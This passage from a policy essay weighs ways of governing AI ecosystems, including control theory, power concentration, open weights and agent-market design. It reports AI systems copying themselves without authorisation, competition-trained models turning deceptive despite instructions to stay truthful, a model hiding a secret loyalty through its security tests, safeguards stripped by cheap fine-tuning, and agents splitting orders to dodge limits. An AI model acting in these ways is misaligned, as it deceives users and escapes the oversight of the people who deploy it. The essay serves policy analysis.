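To gauge how near the ecosystem scenario is, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and others where they made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws. They concede that this isn't evolution yet, because the copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and survive at different rates for many generations. Boudry nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how worried to be than about policy.

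Enforcing such a ban requires telling a breeder's system from a wild one. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that this distinction will be hard to govern until regulators can measure how evolvable a deployment is. They want risk assessments to cover the whole agent system as well as the model. This seems right, because a model that cannot copy itself may still run inside software that can.

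The argument from selection is strongest once people have lost control of copying. Until then, the people who hold the weights and servers decide which systems are copied. For now, Hendrycks's case therefore depends on his fourth step, that competition will push those people into choosing badly.

### What competition does to models

Boudry doubts that a deployed language model has anything to gain from deception, because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. But developers train each version on users' ratings of the last one, so a habit of flattering or misleading users can spread without benefiting the model.

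In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University tested what happens when models compete for an audience. They had two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played customers, voters and readers with various personalities, and chose between competing texts. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning texts. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

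| Setting | Gain from training | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

The side effects appeared even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can override a developer's instructions. The size of the effects is less certain. The reported figures are relative increases, so one such as 188.6 percent may partly reflect a low starting point, and simulated readers may be easier or harder to fool than real ones.

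The experiment is also a case of breeding, because El and Zou controlled every step. They could have penalised false claims in training and measured the results again. They showed that selecting for the approval of an audience that cannot check the facts rewards some dishonesty. If customers could check the claims, or a regulator fined sellers for making false ones, the competition would reward different texts. The experiment gives no reason to think such interventions would fail.

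### Machinery that maintains itself

A more sweeping argument from evolution is called substrate-needs convergence. It concerns AI that does not exist yet, which could learn and also repair, replace and reproduce its own hardware without human help. Its proponents reason that every part of such machinery affects its surroundings in countless ways, and that any effect that helps a part last longer or multiply will become more common, whether or not anyone notices it. They argue that a control system can correct only the effects it can sense, model and act on, which are a small fraction of the total, and that this fraction shrinks as the machinery becomes more complex. Since machines also need different physical conditions from people, the proponents conclude that the machinery will eventually change the environment to meet its own needs until people cannot survive, however friendly the first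 machines were.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "control covers only some effects" to "the remaining effects add up to disaster". A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every air molecule, because it corrects the one quantity that matters, temperature. Proponents would need to show either that controlling any manageable set of quantities would fail to protect human life, or that the machinery must evolve past any safeguard on those quantities. Critics reply that the success of control would depend on the particular machines and world, and that many independent safeguards might hold for a very long time. Proponents answer that safeguards work for machinery whose functions stay fixed, whereas learning machinery keeps acquiring new ones. That is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that control is impossible. It also has little bearing on today's data centres,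 which cannot build or repair themselves.

The law of requisite variety, however, is an exact result about what a controller with limited responses can do. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety is the number of different possibilities, often counted in bits, with each extra bit doubling the number.

Suppose 1,024 equally likely disturbances can affect a market of purchasing agents, which is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A regulator has 64 possible responses, or 6 bits. If the regulator has a fixed response for each disturbance, at least one response has to serve 16 or more disturbances, because 1,024 divided by 64 is 16. If different disturbances under the same response lead to different outcomes, at least 16 outcomes remain possible. In Ashby's terms:

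H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

H is measured in bits, so at least 10 − 6 = 4 bits of uncertainty remain. A cleverer regulator with the same 64 responses cannot get below 4 bits. Sceptics argue that a deployed AI ecosystem, with millions of agents and users, produces far more variety than any government office can match.

The result depends on several assumptions, some of which make control look easier than it is. The regulator in the example identifies each disturbance perfectly and responds in time, but a real one would make mistakes and face delays. Other assumptions make control look harder. The example treats all disturbances as equally likely, which they rarely are, so the real uncertainty may be well under 10 bits. Markets also absorb some shocks without help. Finally, a regulator rarely needs one exact outcome, and if all 16 remaining outcomes are acceptable, it has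 succeeded.

The regulator doesn't have to work alone, either. Ten hosts that can each allow or block a type of request have 1,024 possible combinations, which matches the number of disturbances, although somebody still has to find the right combination. A rule that makes agents behave more alike also helps, by reducing the variety that needs a response.

Ashby's law is a serious obstacle to fine steering but hardly any obstacle to halting an agent. The law rests on the assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes. That assumption fails when a host cuts the power, because the agent stops running in all 1,024 situations. One bit, run or stop, is then enough, though the regulator still has to judge when to use it.

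### Gradual disempowerment

Even if stopping a system takes only one bit, somebody must be willing and able to order the stop. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose that ability without any AI system seizing power. They assume that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but these institutions also serve people because they cannot function without them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.

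If AI systems do the work instead, that reason weakens. People also lose leverage to press for change, since employers can ignore a strike by workers who are easy to replace. An institution that already profits from harming people may pursue those profits more effectively with capable AI systems than it did with human staff.

The economic part of the argument starts from the fact that consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and that about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. Most production therefore responds to what people want, and most people can pay for it because they work. As AI improves, a firm that insists on human staff or close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't. Employers and workers who expect more automation also invest less in human skills, which makes it easier to replace more workers.

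Workers could lose economic influence even during a boom. Suppose the economy doubles while labour's share of income falls from 60 to 30 percent. Workers as a whole earn as much as before, but their share of the spending that guides production has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call the more extreme version absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

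Culture and politics follow a similar course. AI systems provide more of what people read and watch, and more of their company, and some of this content may spread by exploiting human weaknesses. A state funded by taxes on AI profits depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. AI-assisted administration may run smoothly while giving citizens little say.

These trends also reinforce one another. For example, people might try to protect their jobs through politics, but firms that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and the resulting laws allow more automation. That is why Kulveit and colleagues think making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. They propose some ways to slow the process, but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. If they are right, a government cannot steer the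 ecosystem from outside, because its revenue, its advisers and its voters' opinions all depend on the systems it wants to change.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in such scenarios always strengthens the trend, and that society slides towards disaster with little resistance. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail and withdraw their money, it will fail even if its finances were sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it well before it can. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval set off by the expected arrival of very advanced AI, and thinks it could come before the technology does.

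The objection exposes a real gap, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that those who profit from automation would have growing means to weaken the resistance. The disagreement is therefore about whether the opposition grows faster than the power of those who profit, and neither paper measures either. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement shows only that some people inside AI companies object early.

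Social resistance would also be an odd kind of steering, because it could be as uncontrolled as a bank run, which often does more damage than the original problem. Jedlička makes gradual disempowerment look less inevitable, but a future of strikes, sudden bans and reversals might be even harder for anyone to direct.

### Control without a centre

Even if people keep the will and the power to intervene, some sceptics expect that a future AI ecosystem will offer them nothing suitable to act on. They reason that competing developers will let AI systems do more and more without approval, including designing and deploying other AI systems. They also expect large central models to give way to many specialised ones that learn from local data, run on local machines and decide for themselves which other systems to trust. The most important behaviour will then emerge from interactions between systems,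 so a regulator could remove any one system without changing that behaviour.

The move to local, specialised systems is a forecast, and the most prominent agents do not yet fit it, because they depend on the same three families of models. Even a system with no centre can respond to intervention at a few points. A central bank changes borrowing and spending across a national economy by raising one interest rate, although nobody directs that economy.

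Network scientists have tried to work out how many such points a controller needs. Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, represented a network of N nodes by the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the state of every node, A records which nodes influence which others, u contains the controller's signals, and B shows where those signals enter. The controller has full control if its signals can move the network from any state to any other in a finite time. This requires the matrix formed from B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B to have rank N, which means the signals can push the network in N independent directions.

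Nobody knows every connection strength in a large network, but Liu, Slotine and Barabási showed how to estimate the number of separate signals a controller needs from the pattern of links alone. In a network of N nodes, M is the largest number of links that can be chosen so that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. The controller needs N − M signals, or one if N − M is zero. This holds for almost any connection strengths.

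If four agents form a chain, each influencing the next, a controller can control them all with one signal to the first. If one agent instead influences the other three directly, the controller needs three signals, because the central agent sends the same influence to all three and cannot move them independently. When Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied this kind of analysis to real networks, they found that a controller would have to drive about 80 percent of the nodes in gene-regulation networks but far fewer in several social networks. The nodes that needed a signal tended not to be the best-connected ones.

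In this model, a provider that sends the same update to 1,000 agents cannot set each agent's behaviour separately. Real providers can give each account its own limits, which lets one company send 1,000 separate signals, so the result is less of an obstacle to steering through a few large providers than it seems.

Noah Cowan and colleagues soon challenged the result itself in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks* (2012). They argued that the high numbers came from ignoring how each node behaves on its own. Most real things return towards normal at their own speed after a disturbance. Once the model includes this, a single signal is enough in principle, provided it enters at a suitable set of nodes. In the example with one central agent, the other three would react to the same signal at different speeds, so a controller could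 move them into different states by timing the signal carefully.

Control with so few signals may not work in practice. Jie Sun and Adilson Motter (2013), in *Controllability Transition and Nonlocality in Network Control*, found that computed control signals often failed even in networks that passed the theoretical test. As they added more signals, the success rate jumped from almost zero to almost one. The minimum number of signals, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to how steerable a network is.

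All of these models also assume fixed links and simple, proportional responses. AI agents switch suppliers, receive new instructions and react to whoever is trying to control them, so they could be harder to steer than the systems in these models. But full control means being able to put every agent into any chosen state, which no regulator needs. Keeping 1,000 purchasing agents from placing orders above $500 is much easier, though it becomes harder if the agents start splitting large orders into several below the limit.

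## The case against central control and for holding back

Opponents of central control who accept that it could work make two arguments against it. The first is that whoever can halt or shape most AI systems can use that power for personal ends. The second is that even an honest authority lacks the knowledge to intervene well.

### How control of AI could replace other people's cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set out the argument from power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the premise that nobody has ever been able to seize a state alone. Plotters need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

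If a plot needs n people, and each has an independent chance p of refusing or informing on the others, the chance that nobody does either is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 percent, that chance is about one in 23,000 for a plot that needs 1,000 people and about 90 percent for a plot that needs ten. Real refusals aren't independent, because people watch what others do, and a plot can survive a few of them. Still, anything that greatly reduces the number of people a plot needs makes it much more dangerous.

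Control of weights and compute could reduce that number as follows:

1. AI systems become good enough to do the work of soldiers, officials, analysts and engineers. The whole argument depends on this step, and present agents are far from replacing an army.
2. The weights supply the skill, and the compute determines how many copies can work at once. Someone who controls both has a workforce without recruiting anyone.
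3. Whoever trains and instructs the copies decides whom they obey. An official who is told to falsify an election count might resign or call a journalist, but a system trained to obey one person might simply do it.
4. The same person can withhold the best model from everyone else, or stop other people's agents, which leaves opponents with weaker tools.
5. Once loyal systems do enough of the essential work, strikes, resignations and mutinies no longer stop the plot.

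Suppose, purely for illustration, that one H100 chip could run an agent that did one civil servant's work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million such chips at the end of 2025, and the US federal government employs roughly two million civilians.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how different people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace military and government staff with AI systems loyal only to that leader. An executive at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model. The model would pass its security tests and act on that loyalty only after the army had bought it. Or a few officials could keep the strongest model to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers and plan their rise to power.

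Some means of control would help someone plotting a coup more than others. A hardware off-switch can only stop chips from working, so its holder could blackmail a hospital but couldn't make the hospital's chips do anything new. Custody of the weights is more dangerous, because the custodian can change what the model does and run as many copies as the available chips allow. But an off-switch could also help with a coup if its holder can use it selectively, because they could shut down everyone else's systems and keep their own running.

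This is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, so no past coup can confirm it. The argument from power is a good reason to divide control but a poor reason for governments to hold back, because if they do nothing, the companies that hold the weights keep their control, and their executives are among the people Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about. The three therefore recommend more oversight of AI developers and rules that prevent AI systems from helping anyone seize power.

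### The information a central authority lacks

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner running an economy would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" that people use when they make their own plans. One of his examples was a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge can be out of date before anyone reports it, and statistics combine cases that differ in important ways.

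Hayek argued that prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, even though most of them don't know what caused the shortage. The furniture maker's purchasing agent can likewise look for brass hinges when steel prices rise, without any official knowing that the firm exists.

Suppose a regulator requires hosts to suspend any purchasing agent whose orders rise tenfold in a day. One agent has malfunctioned, another is buying for a builder whose usual supplier has gone bankrupt, and a third is buying hospital beds after a flood. The logs might show the same jump in all three cases. The regulator could ask each owner for an explanation, but 10,000 enquiries of 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

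Deciding whether a stop would do more good than harm can also require a lot of knowledge. The regulator has to know what useful work would end, who depends on it and whether they have a substitute. Hayek expected central authorities to lack this kind of knowledge.

The argument is weaker when the harm falls on third parties. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, the price its owner pays for the agent doesn't include the damage. A central authority that knows little about each firm's circumstances can also be the only one to notice a pattern across firms, such as the price-matching among hinge suppliers that shows up only in their combined logs.

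In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted some regulation, such as bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, he compared good policy to gardening, in which people provide the conditions for growth without shaping every plant. His argument therefore counts most heavily against an authority that directs particular AI agents from day to day, and much less against a general ban on breaking into computers or against stopping an agent that is already doing so.

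Ball applies a related idea of Hayek's, the distinction between rules that serve a particular goal and rules that set out how people will solve problems. He thinks absolute control of AI development probably can't be achieved, and wants governance to aim for "a modicum of order". In his proposal, the government authorises several private bodies to certify AI developers that opt in. Certified developers gain protection from some lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Because the bodies would compete and try different methods, a bad method would not necessarily spread to the whole industry. Ball includes safeguards because developers might look for the most lenient body, so even this fairly decentralised scheme needs the government to oversee the certifying bodies.

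### Preparing for harm instead of restricting access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new technology. They contrast nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful models, with resilience, which makes society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from the harm people do with those models.

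They prefer resilience partly because a model often has too little context to determine how someone will use its output. A persuasive email might be an advertisement or a fraud, and the text alone may not show which. But an email service can see that the same message went to a million strangers, and a bank can see an odd payment. Defences at those points also work against criminals who write their own emails or use an unrestricted model.

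Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and leaves society dependent on a few providers, so that one flaw affects everyone. Suppose a host has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly blocking an essential service. With ten independent hosts, the average customer suffers as many mistakes as with one, but the chance that all ten block the service in the same year is about one in ten trillion, so customers who are blocked can almost always move to another host. Real hosts are less independent, because they copy one another's rules and often run the same models, but several hosts are still safer than one.

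The case for resilience depends on how quickly harm arrives and whether people can recover from it. A bank can refund a victim of fraud and improve its filters before the next attempt. If a single event could kill millions of people, society can't rely on recovering afterwards, and restricting access may be justified. Speed matters because defenders need time to install defences. OpenAI reports that weekly Codex users rose more than sixfold in four months, which suggests that adoption can be faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity implies. However, a count of users doesn't show how much their employers have changed.

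The US administration has also resisted slowing AI, mainly because it wants to stay ahead of other countries. In his executive order of December 2025, which set federal policy going into 2026, President Trump described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. He called for national rules that impose as little burden as possible, and argued that 50 different sets of state rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups.

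Those reasons differ from Hayek's. A government that wants to win a race may want strong central powers as long as they don't slow its own companies. The order told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and in June 2026 the administration issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Its policy therefore only weakly supports a general principle of holding back. Advocates of a slowdown still have to answer the objection that a country that restrains only its own companies may lose influence over AI to countries that don't restrain theirs.

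### When restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Restrictions can also drive people to AI services that nobody monitors. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues against limiting access to open-weight models because he expects such limits, if governments offer no supervised alternative, to increase unofficial use, make countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies and push customers towards providers outside Western regulation. A regulator might then record fewer dangerous uses simply because it could see fewer of them.

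Gomes is particularly concerned about countries that can't train their own models. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips that AI needs. A government elsewhere can download a small open-weight model, adapt it to local languages and run it on ordinary servers. Without that option, it has to send its data to a foreign company, which can raise the price or cut off access. Restricting open weights for safety therefore increases the concentration of power that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

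Gomes's evidence that restrictions move activity elsewhere is suggestive but limited. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or 0.3 percent of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Many more networks may have gone undetected. Gomes also cites a Gartner survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That shows that people break workplace rules, but not whether the rules reduced total use. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar places with and without restrictions, and counting both the use that moved and the use that stopped.

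Gomes also argues that restricting downloads doesn't address a more basic weakness. Researchers removed the safeguards from one of OpenAI's hosted models, as well as from an open-weight one, by further training on as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. However, a host can inspect the training examples and close the customer's account, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

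Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He would rather leave the weights widely available and put controls in the chips that run them. He suggests three initial rules for chips that can produce signed records of their work:

- Any training run above a set size must leave a signed record of how much computing it used and on which chips.
- The most capable models must run only as approved copies, tied to particular hardware.
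- Chips must report regularly that they comply. A chip that misses a report loses some of its capability but doesn't shut down at once.

Gomes says these rules don't restrict how anyone deploys a model, but the second one clearly does. If the strongest models can run only as approved copies, people may be allowed to download the weights but not use them. His proposal could leave small models more open than a ban on downloads would, while giving whoever approves the copies more control over the large ones.

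Gomes acknowledges that such controls would themselves be dangerous. A government could use them to monitor legitimate research, hurt a favoured company's competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. He quotes Sastry and colleagues' warning that compute governance could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off.

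### OpenAI and Cursor

Private companies already have some of these means of control. Cursor is a popular coding tool whose users could choose among several companies' models, including OpenAI's. SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

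OpenAI gave its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both businesses. The Cursor contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI also said it would not give Cursor any future models.

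OpenAI had a commercial interest in the decision too, since its own coding agent, Codex, competes with Cursor. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a tool of competition. OpenAI could have been sincerely worried about its terms and also pleased to weaken a rival. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and no independent body had to approve the decision.

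The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds the newer Astra models. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic notes that almost nothing is known about these protections, and OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

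The episode did much less damage than a sudden shutdown would have. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, and existing models stayed available throughout. Constantin points out that after a cutoff, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly. Competition protected users because they could choose other models and both companies stood to lose business. If there had been only one supplier of capable models, Cursor would have had much less bargaining power.

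But OpenAI used its position without having to cut anyone off. SpaceX spent three months negotiating with a supplier that could withhold its newest models, and ended up with stricter terms. Those terms may be entirely reasonable, but a private company still used its control of hosted access to put pressure on a competitor, and developers who depended on the tool had no formal say.

### Safeguards on whoever holds control

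Supporters of control points reply that societies already give people dangerous powers and limit how they use them. Police can search a house, for example, but usually need a warrant. The main limits supporters propose for AI are shared authorisation, published criteria, expiry dates and judicial review.

Gomes would require shared authorisation for shutdowns and for revoking licences, so that no government, vendor or regulator has sole control. Suppose any three of five keyholders can order a stop, and each decides independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of being willing to abuse the power, the chance that at least three are willing is just under 1 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance of agreeing in time in a real emergency, the chance that at least three do is about 94 percent. The voting rule relies on independent keyholders to distinguish an emergency from a pretext, which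 they often can.

These figures depend heavily on that independence. Five officials who owe their jobs to the same president are little better than one. They may also all rely on the same mistaken report, and extra signatures would then do nothing to solve Hayek's problem.

Published criteria let companies know what will trigger an intervention and let others judge whether it was justified. In Gomes's scheme, inspectors would look more closely if a chip's activity didn't match its declared work, if its owner missed required reports, if a training run exceeded an agreed limit or if a credible third party reported a violation. Penalties would begin with an order to fix the problem and become more severe if the violation continued. Such criteria make it harder to punish a competitor or critic on a whim. But they can't cover every circumstance, and someone who knows where the limit is can stay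 just below it.

An expiry date forces an authority to justify its power again. Without one, controls that a government adopts during a crisis can easily outlast the crisis. But renewal can become routine. The US declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. An expiry date works better if renewal requires a new vote and fresh evidence, and if someone other than the holder of the power decides.

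Judicial review does the most to bring local knowledge into a decision. The builder whose agent a regulator suspended can explain to a judge that the usual supplier went bankrupt. Gomes also proposes recording every enforcement action in a log that nobody can secretly alter, and letting civil society groups use it to challenge actions before independent reviewers. But review usually comes after the harm. A court can order compensation for a wrongly suspended business, but the money may come too late to save it. Review also depends on officials obeying the courts, so it protects people much better from a corrupt regulator than from a plotter who has already replaced those officials with AI systems.

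None of these safeguards would detect a secret loyalty in a model. The keyholders could follow every procedure for stopping chips while the army bought a system that one executive had trained to betray it. The safeguards also wouldn't stop someone inside an AI company from misusing a powerful model built there, since that person wouldn't need to stop any chips. To address these dangers, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier.

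Giving a regulator more information also conflicts with limiting its power. A regulator that knows why each firm's agent is buying hinges will make fewer mistakes, but it can also learn a great deal about who is organising a protest. Gomes hopes that cryptographic proofs can reveal narrow facts, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, without exposing the model or its data. Such proofs would help to enforce limits on training, but the regulator would still have to ask someone who knew whether an unusual order was a malfunction or a response to a flood.

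Most of these safeguards are also designed for governments, and OpenAI needed no outside approval to give notice to Cursor. A law or contract could require a large provider to tell a customer which terms it had broken and how to fix the breach, and to let an arbitrator decide before access ended. A delay of several weeks would be reasonable in a commercial dispute like the one with Cursor, but far too long if a customer's agent were breaking into other people's computers. The provider would therefore still need the power to suspend an account immediately and defend the decision afterwards.

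## The case for governing how AI systems interact

Advocates of governing interactions want rules for how AI agents meet, trade and settle disputes. They think such rules can prevent many harms without anyone controlling each agent or owning the chips it runs on. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this with road safety, where traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras supplement driver training by changing the conditions in which everyone drives.

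Supporters of this position think people can shape the outcomes that arise between AI systems by changing the rules under which agents deal with one another. They agree with the sceptics that these include many of the most important outcomes, and with Hayek that no central office knows enough to direct each firm's agent.

### Ostrom and overlapping authorities

The idea owes much to Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. Many scholars had assumed that people who share a fishery or pasture will ruin it unless a government takes control or someone divides it into private plots. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had managed shared resources under their own rules, some for centuries.

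In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishers used to fight over the best spots. They eventually agreed to draw lots for named spots each September and then move one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

Ostrom drew eight design principles from the arrangements that lasted. The right-hand column is only one way of applying them to AI agents, because she was not writing about software.

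| Ostrom's principle | Possible counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Identifiers show which agents belong to a marketplace |
| Rules fit local conditions | Hinge sales and hospital supplies have different limits |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Buyers and sellers vote on marketplace rules |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | Participants share logs and reports of incidents |
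| Penalties start small and grow | Slower access, then suspension, then exclusion |
| Disputes are cheap to settle | The marketplace arbitrates and can reverse a sale |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Regulators recognise the marketplace's rules |
| Large systems have several layers | Marketplace rules sit within payment-network rules and national law |

Ostrom used the word "polycentric" for a system with many independent, overlapping authorities. Reid and colleagues apply it to agents on the open internet that voluntarily adopt common standards and check whether other agents follow them. This would need registries and reputation systems, which they judge to be largely immature.

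Most of the communities Ostrom studied were small, and their members expected to deal with one another for years. But an AI agent's owner can abandon one identity and create another in seconds. This makes Ostrom's first principle, knowing who belongs, much harder to satisfy, and most of the proposed mechanisms start with it. Researchers have begun to test Ostrom's ideas on groups of AI agents that share a resource.

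### Identifiers, permissions and reversals

Chan and colleagues use the term agent infrastructure for technical systems and shared protocols, outside the agents themselves, that shape how agents affect the world around them. One example is an agent identifier, a unique label for one running copy of an agent that works for a particular user. The identifier can carry certificates, such as one stating which tools the agent can use. If the agent starts other agents to do parts of a job, their identifiers can point back to the original agent.

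Identity binding links an AI agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only for a good reason, such as a lawsuit. This would still reduce anonymity, and Chan and colleagues warn that it could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

Permissions limit what an identified agent may do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by South and colleagues to extend the login standards that websites already use. The proposal would give agents their own credentials and turn permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that an auditor can check. The furniture maker could write "buy hinges, up to $500 a week", and the software would enforce it.

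Such limits have to stay current. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While negotiations are under way, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before committing. The marketplace could also impose a clearance period, which would give either firm time to intervene before a deal becomes final.

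A website can give AI agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If malicious instructions start spreading between agents, the website's owner can slow or close that entrance while people continue to use the ordinary one. Agents might choose the separate entrance because it is easier for them to use or allows more requests per minute. But this incentive may weaken because agents are getting better at using websites designed for people.

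Chan and colleagues also want more ways to undo an agent's actions, as banks already reverse fraudulent payments. But nobody can undo a physical injury, and owners might become careless if their agents' actions are easy to reverse. Insurance could reduce this carelessness by making the owner pay part of each loss.

### Markets designed for agents

Two papers from Google DeepMind extend these ideas to whole markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. They ask whether people design this economy deliberately and how easily trouble can spread beyond it. They think present trends lead to an unplanned economy with few barriers, in which a crash among agents would quickly hurt people. Keeping the agent economy partly separate is difficult because no single company can decide this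 for everyone.

The paper suggests a special currency for agents as one barrier, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. It also raises the option of giving each user an equal amount to spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing time, which is meant to stop wealthy users' agents from outbidding everyone else's. Agents would still differ in ability, and the paper cites early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals.

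Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any task people routinely do. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that divide up the work, so testing each agent separately could miss it. They propose several layers of protection, including shutdown mechanisms for individual agents and monitoring of the whole network. The primary layer is the design of the market:

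- Every agent has a cryptographic identity tied to a verified legal owner.
- Agents pay for costs they impose on others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text pays a higher fee to add more.
- A small tax on each transaction discourages agents from flooding others with offers.
- Circuit breakers slow or halt trading when activity passes a danger threshold, starting with the agents or submarkets responsible.
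- An agent deposits a bond before taking on high-stakes work and loses it if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.

If cheating gains an agent's owner $500 and the overseer detects it one time in five, the bond has to exceed $2,500 to make cheating unprofitable, assuming the owner keeps the gain and suffers no other penalty. A large company could easily afford that for each of its agents, but a small one might not be able to, so a rule meant to build trust could also reduce competition.

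Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a population of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because overseers can regulate visible transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning. That seems plausible for payments and contracts, but less convincing for coordination that leaves no obvious trace, such as sellers' agents learning to keep prices high by watching one another. The framework is a proposal for a future network, and nobody has tested it at that scale.

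Knowing an agent's identity makes it easier to assign liability when that agent alone does something wrong. When several agents contribute to the harm, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) proposes treating the coordinated group as a single responsible entity, as the law treats a corporation. But a corporation has assets and directors, while a temporary group of agents from ten firms may have neither, so a court would still have to divide the damages among the firms.

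### How to damp a price swing

Some failures involve no wrongdoing. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents and be beyond any single organisation's control. For example, many buyers' agents might all move to the cheapest seller and set off price swings. A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

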